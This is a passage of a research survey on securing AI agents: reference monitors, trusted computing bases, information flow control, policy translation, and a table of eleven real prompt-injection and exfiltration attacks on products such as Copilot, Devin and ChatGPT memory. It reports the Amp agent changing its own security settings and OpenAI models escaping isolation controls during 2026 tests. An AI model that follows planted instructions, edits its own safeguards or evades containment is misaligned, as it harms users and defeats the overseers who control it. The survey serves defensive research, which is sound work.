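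Pandey and colleagues suggest that stores work out a skill's abilities from its files instead of relying on the author. Reviewers could then start with the riskiest combinations, such as the 397 skills that could both read credentials and send data out. They haven't built or tested such a system. For it to protect users, the agent would also have to enforce the resulting limits, for example with a sandbox. Even then, the limits would apply only to what the agent runs, and ClawHavoc had Mac users paste the command into the terminal themselves.

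## A research agenda drawn from systems security

ClawHub's scanners, CaMeL's labels and Chrome's origin lists each protect one part of one kind of application. In December 2025, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues asked how to secure agents in general in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. The team came from Google, Meta, several US universities and two security groups. In May 2026, many of them restated the argument in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which they have since revised.

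Both papers argue that developers should enforce security outside the model, and the second explicitly calls for treating the model as untrusted. Operating systems already treat programs this way: the kernel enforces the rules whether or not a program is well behaved. If an agent's model tries to send a private file to a stranger and the reference monitor blocks the request, no security failure has occurred, whether the model was misled, made a mistake or had aims of its own.

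In this design, the trusted computing base (TCB) contains the host's operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. If the system uses information flow control, the TCB also contains the labels and the code that updates them. The monitor can consist of several programs, such as one in front of the tools and another where traffic leaves the network, as long as together they check every action that matters. These programs must also withstand attacks by the model, just as a kernel must cope with any request from a hostile program.

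In 2023, Iqbal and colleagues recommended sandboxes and permissions for ChatGPT plugins. The two later papers focus on why such methods are hard to apply to agents.

### Four obstacles

Security engineers normally build the TCB from parts that behave predictably. For example, a processor's no-execute (NX) bit marks a region of memory as data so that the processor never runs its contents as a program. Christodorescu and colleagues ask readers to imagine building on an NX bit that works only most of the time. A model that applies a policy correctly in 99% of cases is a similarly unreliable foundation. Nobody can prove that it will always apply the policy, because there is no exact specification of what it will allow.

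The 2025 paper describes the model as a central part of the TCB in many existing agents, while the 2026 paper moves it outside. But a model returns to the TCB whenever a developer uses one to write the policy or approve actions, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Developers can reduce this dependence by checking the model against facts it can't change. An earlier system, SkillFence, used people's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant that had misunderstood them. Christodorescu and colleagues still think that building provable defences on a probabilistic TCB may be impossible.

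Policies are also difficult to design because they have to change with the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done, then asks it to summarise the same issue. Only the first task requires permission to post a comment. The system could clear the context window and write a new policy from the second request alone, but the agent would forget what it had learned. If the system keeps the context, an outsider's text in the issue could influence the new policy. The 2025 paper calls for policy languages precise enough for software to calculate how each new policy changes the agent's total access.

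It is also unclear where to enforce a policy. Each layer of a conventional computer has the information it needs for its own decisions. The operating system controls which folders a browser may write to, while the browser controls which cookies each website receives. An agent turns a sentence straight into clicks, shell commands and tool calls, so no layer can directly enforce a rule such as "do not share sensitive data".

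CaMeL's programs and ceLLMate's checks on web requests each supply a missing layer, but CaMeL needs tools with well-defined meanings, and ceLLMate covers only the browser. An agent that also has a shell could use it to take an action that ceLLMate would block in the browser, so complete mediation requires a check on every route to an action.

Finally, some instructions that arrive during the work are useful. While summarising issue 745, an agent may find that the issue depends on another and decide to summarise both, which the user didn't ask for but would probably appreciate. Tool descriptions and ClawHub skills are also instructions from outside, and an agent can't use them without following them.

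Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches more code while it runs. Web pages do it constantly, and browsers limit the risk with content security policies, the same-origin policy and sandboxed frames. Subresource Integrity checks that a script hasn't changed since the site's developer approved it. Android's designers discourage dynamic loading altogether.

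The comparison is useful because it shifts the focus from recognising hostile instructions to limiting what any new instruction can do. But a browser can identify the address a script came from, whereas an agent often can't identify where an instruction originated. Developers also can't sandbox part of a context window. They can train the model to give some text less authority, but that protection is probabilistic. And a website's owner chooses which scripts its pages load, while an agent's user gives an incomplete request and expects the agent to find the rest.

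### Eleven attacks and five principles

Both papers analyse the same 11 attacks on real products and tools. They use three principles common in this field (least privilege, complete mediation and secure information flow) and add two more. TCB tamper resistance means that an attacker can't alter the trusted parts of the system. The "human weak link" principle requires a design to account for mistakes by users, administrators and developers.

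According to the papers' table, all 11 attacks broke secure information flow. The last column below lists the other principles each attack broke.

| Target | What happened | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A hostile message led Copilot to hide private data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (open ports) | The coding agent made its own files public on the web | Least privilege |
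| Devin (secrets) | The agent sent access keys to an attacker | Least privilege |
| Cursor | A ticket in a project tracker led the code editor to leak keys | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | A command exempt from approval sent out secrets | Least privilege |
| Computer-use agents ("AI ClickFix") | A web page persuaded an agent to run a hostile command | Least privilege, human weak link |
| ChatGPT memory ("SpAIware") | A saved memory sent later conversations to an attacker | TCB tamper resistance |
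| Amp | The coding agent changed its own security settings | TCB tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | A script in the chat page stole the user's login | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools ("Terminal DiLLMa") | The terminal obeyed control codes in a model's output | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | The browser agent copied personal details to an attacker's page | Human weak link |

Six of the attacks broke least privilege, three broke complete mediation, and two broke each of the remaining principles.

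### Spyware in ChatGPT's memory

*Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack that could outlast the conversation in which it began. When a user of the ChatGPT app for Mac opened a hostile document or website, text in it made ChatGPT save instructions as a memory. ChatGPT loads its memories into every new conversation, so the instructions returned each time and made it send the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker.

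In April 2023, Rehberger had reported the route by which the data left. OpenAI partly fixed it that December, but only on the web, and later released Mac and Android apps with the same weakness. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a website could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed that report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. A month later Rehberger sent a demonstration that combined the two flaws, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September. Like the later patches to Copilot and Agentforce, the fix blocked the route by which data left. At the time of the post, untrusted text could still write to ChatGPT's memory.

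Christodorescu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm each memory before the app saves it, as some other agents do. That would protect the memory itself if the user noticed that something was wrong.

The table in the 2026 paper lists failures of tamper resistance and information flow for SpAIware. The text adds a failure of least privilege, because the app could contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it. If the table included this failure, seven of the 11 attacks would involve a failure of least privilege. The text also attributes two failures to the attack on Cursor that the table omits. The totals therefore depend on judgements that the researchers made inconsistently.

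### What hand-picked incidents can show

Rehberger found 10 of the 11 attacks and co-wrote the 2025 paper. Most of his attacks involve stolen data, which helps explain why secure information flow appears in every row. The researchers also interpret that principle broadly. They count the Devin attack that made files public as a violation partly because the agent accepted instructions from an unknown source. By that standard, every indirect prompt injection violates the principle. The 11 out of 11 result therefore doesn't show how common such failures are among agents in general.

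The incidents are better evidence that products from several companies lacked protections that older systems have. They also help separate problems engineers can fix now from those that need research. Amp's developers could stop the agent from editing its own security settings, and Devin's developers could limit which ports their agent may open. For Operator, the 2025 paper recommends sandboxing or information flow control, but says that nobody yet knows how to build such a mechanism for a model.

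The researchers expect the three main mechanisms in their 2026 paper to eliminate a large fraction of attacks. That is a reasonable inference from the cases, but they did not test it by building the mechanisms and repeating the attacks against them.

### Separating instructions from data

The first research problem is to find an equivalent of the NX bit for the context window.

Success would require a precise definition of the separation between instructions and data, and a model that provably follows it while remaining practical to use. Under the usual definition, the model should ignore any instruction in text marked as data. Training alone hasn't achieved this, as the attacks on StruQ showed. Images, audio and video make the problem harder because they can carry instructions too.

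Detectors have the same problem. Data Sentinel, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, gives a model a secret key and checks whether the model can still repeat it after reading a suspicious text. The key and the text share a context window, so an attack can make the model both return the key and carry out the attacker's task.

The usual definition is also too strict for agents that have to follow documentation or other useful instructions. In conventional systems, control-flow integrity restricts the paths that a running program may take. Agents have no equivalent policy for deciding which new instructions they may follow.

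Even perfect separation would leave some attacks possible. A tool's description might contain an example with a harmful value, which a model could copy without obeying any instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that acts on data must produce output that reflects the data. Memory protection has a similar gap, since attackers who can't run their own code can still string together pieces of code already on the computer.

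### Generating policies that match the user's intent

A reference monitor can only enforce the policy it has. Christodorescu and colleagues report that Progent, which restricts individual tool calls, cut the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2% in one evaluation, but results like this depend on someone supplying a suitable policy. Existing systems that translate natural language into policies usually rely on a model and don't validate its output.

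*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for such translations. Let N be the user's request, together with any other rules written in ordinary language, and let P be the formal policy. The translation is correct if, for every action a and every state s that the system can reach,

P allows a in s ⇔ N allows a in s.

The paper calls this mutual entailment. If P allows something that N forbids, an attacker may be able to exploit the difference. If P forbids something that N allows, the agent may be unable to finish the job.

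A program can evaluate P but not N. For example, two colleagues could reasonably disagree about whether a request to comment that the work is done also allows the agent to close the issue. Any automatic comparison of P with N therefore involves judgement and will sometimes be wrong.

The paper suggests three ways to make the problem more manageable. Developers could define the terms, for instance by listing which sites count as trusted and which data as sensitive. They could restrict the form of the request and the policy to make comparing them more reliable. Or they could build a translator with a known limit on how far P can depart from N, and update P as the task develops. All three are open research problems.

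Christodorescu and colleagues suggest a more immediate use for models, as assistants that ask the user about gaps in a request before work begins. Such a question could settle whether to close the issue. It would help less when an agent discovers what it needs an hour into the task, and too many questions would bring back approval fatigue. For now, vendors leave users to do some of the work of limiting an agent's access. OpenAI's documentation, for example, advises users to enable only the connectors that the current task needs.

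### Tracking information through a model

A coding agent may need an access key to upload a finished program to the company's server, but it should send the key nowhere else. Information flow control can express this rule, as CaMeL does for variables in a program. Tracking information flow inside a model would require labelling each output with only the inputs that influenced it. At present, the software must treat every output as influenced by every input, which causes label creep, where outputs accumulate restrictions they don't need.

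The 2026 paper describes three possible approaches:

- Replace yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input.
- Remove or change an input, run the model again and measure how its actions change.
- Study the model's internal workings closely enough to extract a simpler procedure that ordinary tracking methods can follow.

Each approach has an obvious difficulty. A policy must either allow or block an action, so an estimate needs a cut-off, and an attacker can try to stay below it. Removing inputs one at a time can miss an influence that two of them share. If two emails contain the same false address, deleting only one of them may not change the result. The third approach depends on understanding large models far better than researchers do now.

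Developers also have to decide how finely to label a model's input. The input is a stream of tokens, with nothing to mark where one source ends and another begins. The paper suggests using boundaries the software already has, such as separate messages or the web origin of each passage.

Better tracking would not settle when to declassify or endorse data. A digital signature on a service's documentation shows who wrote it, which might justify trusting the documentation for a limited purpose, but the signature doesn't show that following it is safe.

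Christodorescu and colleagues also raise longer-term questions. One is whether developers could alter a trained model so that the part handling a sensitive function discards its output when a policy forbids it. Another is what assumption a security proof for agents should start from. Cryptographers start from a mathematical problem they believe is hard, and operating system designers start from a trusted computing base that attackers can't tamper with. Nobody has identified a comparable starting point for a system that relies on a model's judgement.

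### Would a robust model be enough?

Supporters of training can point to recent robustness scores and to the many tasks that CaMeL fails to complete. The 2026 paper accepts much of this, acknowledging that defences within the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside it require engineering work and lower speed and usefulness.

Its first reply is that natural language is ambiguous, so permission shouldn't depend only on how a model interprets a request. This argument is less persuasive for open-ended requests, because whoever writes the policy has to resolve the same ambiguity.

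The second reply is stronger. A model may behave differently when it repeats a task, and even with the randomness turned off, an attacker can alter the input until the model does something forbidden. A fixed check gives the same answer no matter how the attacker words the text. A guard model doesn't provide this assurance, because attackers can optimise one piece of text against the main model and another against the guard, then combine them.

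The researchers support designs in which models interpret requests and make plans while separate code authorises each protected action. They do not want developers to abandon robust models. A more robust model would propose fewer forbidden actions, so the checks would interrupt its work less often.

### Can a boundary contain a capable model?

The opposite objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find and exploit a weakness in any boundary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

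The revised version of *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the controls only partly followed the paper's principles, so the incident doesn't show that containment is impossible. The containment boundary has to cover shared services and indirect routes as well as direct connections.

The paper also argues that explicit policies are easier to improve than a model's behaviour. People can read the rule behind a decision, and software can check the rule against a specification. Developers can also tighten a policy without losing earlier protection. If the new policy P′ permits only some of the actions that P permitted, then

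P′ ⊆ P,

and everything that P blocked remains blocked, as long as the enforcement works. Retraining a model offers no such guarantee.

This is a good argument for having a boundary, but a weaker one for relying on it alone. Almost any escape can be explained afterwards as an incomplete application of the principles, so no number of incidents could refute the reply. In practice, developers need to find the gaps before a capable model does, which the paper concedes is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. In response to the incident, OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access, and it is also putting more work into alignment and into monitoring the models' reasoning.

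### A proposal from network security

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) also proposes enforcement outside the agent, but bases its design on computer networks. It would pair each agent with a sidecar, a separate program that intercepts the agent's messages, tool calls and requests for files. The sidecar allows each one, removes part of it, blocks it or asks the user. A central controller that the agents can't reach supplies the rules.

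Network designers usually prefer to put a function in the computers at either end of a connection when only those computers can perform it completely. Tran and colleagues argue that this principle supports their design. The agent is the endpoint here, and it can't reliably block its own leaks if an attacker can manipulate it.

The agent would also be denied all communication by default. For each task, it would receive a capability that specifies the permitted destination, type of data and purpose. These capabilities resemble the tokens that Hardy proposed in 1988, but also specify a purpose. Nobody has yet worked out how detailed they should be.

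This proposal gives more weight to leaks that happen without an attacker. A fixed rule can stop an agent from contacting an unknown server, but not from oversharing with an approved one, as when an assistant sends medical details to a travel app. Tran and colleagues therefore want to turn the norms of contextual integrity into checks on the sender, recipient, task and data labels at every step. Fixed rules would decide clear cases, and models approved by the controller would separately evaluate cases that depend on context. This could catch the medical disclosure, but it would also put a probabilistic model back into the TCB.

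### The app store roadmap of 2024

Zhao and colleagues had proposed a different agenda two years earlier, modelled on research into mobile app stores. Under their agenda, researchers first collect apps, their descriptions and user reviews, then analyse security and privacy, and finally study developers, competition and market trends.

Most of the risks in the roadmap are familiar from phones, including cloned apps, malicious apps, intrusive tracking, advertising fraud and fake reviews. It lists prompt injection as one of many kinds of app vulnerability. It also identifies ways language models make these problems worse. An app that generates its content as it runs can break a store's rules after passing review, and fraudsters can generate convincing fake reviews in bulk.

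Its advice is mainly for store operators. They should require a security checklist with each submission, give developers automated scanners to use before submitting, review riskier apps more strictly and pay outsiders who report flaws. ClawHub's scanners resemble part of this programme, and their conflicting results show how hard it is to carry out.

The roadmap covers which apps a store should admit, while the systems agenda covers which actions an agent should be able to take. A store can remove a malicious skill before anyone installs it, which a reference monitor can't do. But store review offers little protection when a well-made email app passes a hostile email to the agent. An agent with third-party apps needs both approaches because they address different attackers.

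The store was also a less stable basis for an agenda than it had seemed. In March 2025, Hou, Zhao and Wang, who had co-written the roadmap, turned to open protocols such as MCP. *The Next Frontier of LLM Applications* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2025) criticised closed stores for tying apps to one platform. It listed the secure execution of plugins as an unsolved problem, because sandboxes slow plugins down and developers can update a plugin at any time. An open protocol lets users install tools from anywhere, so no single store can review them all.

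### Lists, standards and conferences

Security organisations and conferences now treat LLM applications and agents as separate subjects. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its list of common web security risks, also has one list for LLM applications and another for agentic applications. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also works on agent security.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, is working on identity and permissions for agents. It says that when one agent delegates work to another, the authority it passes on should narrow at each step. This would help with the weakness that Peters-Gill and colleagues found in groups of CaMeL agents, where one agent treated another's request as if it came entirely from the user.

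Academic researchers have new places to publish, including the Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on AI and Agentic Systems (ACM CAIS), held in San Jose in May 2026. Its *Call for Papers* made security and privacy one of five themes, with topics including prompt injection, privacy in multi-agent systems, and ways to verify that an agent behaves securely. The *CAIS 2026 Program* lists 63 research papers and 46 demonstrations across all the themes. The organisers encouraged researchers to submit their code and data so that others could reproduce the results.

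Older venues now cover the subject too. AISec, an ACM workshop on AI and security now in its 19th edition, lists a talk by Boris Köpf, one of the designers of FIDES, on information flow control for agents.
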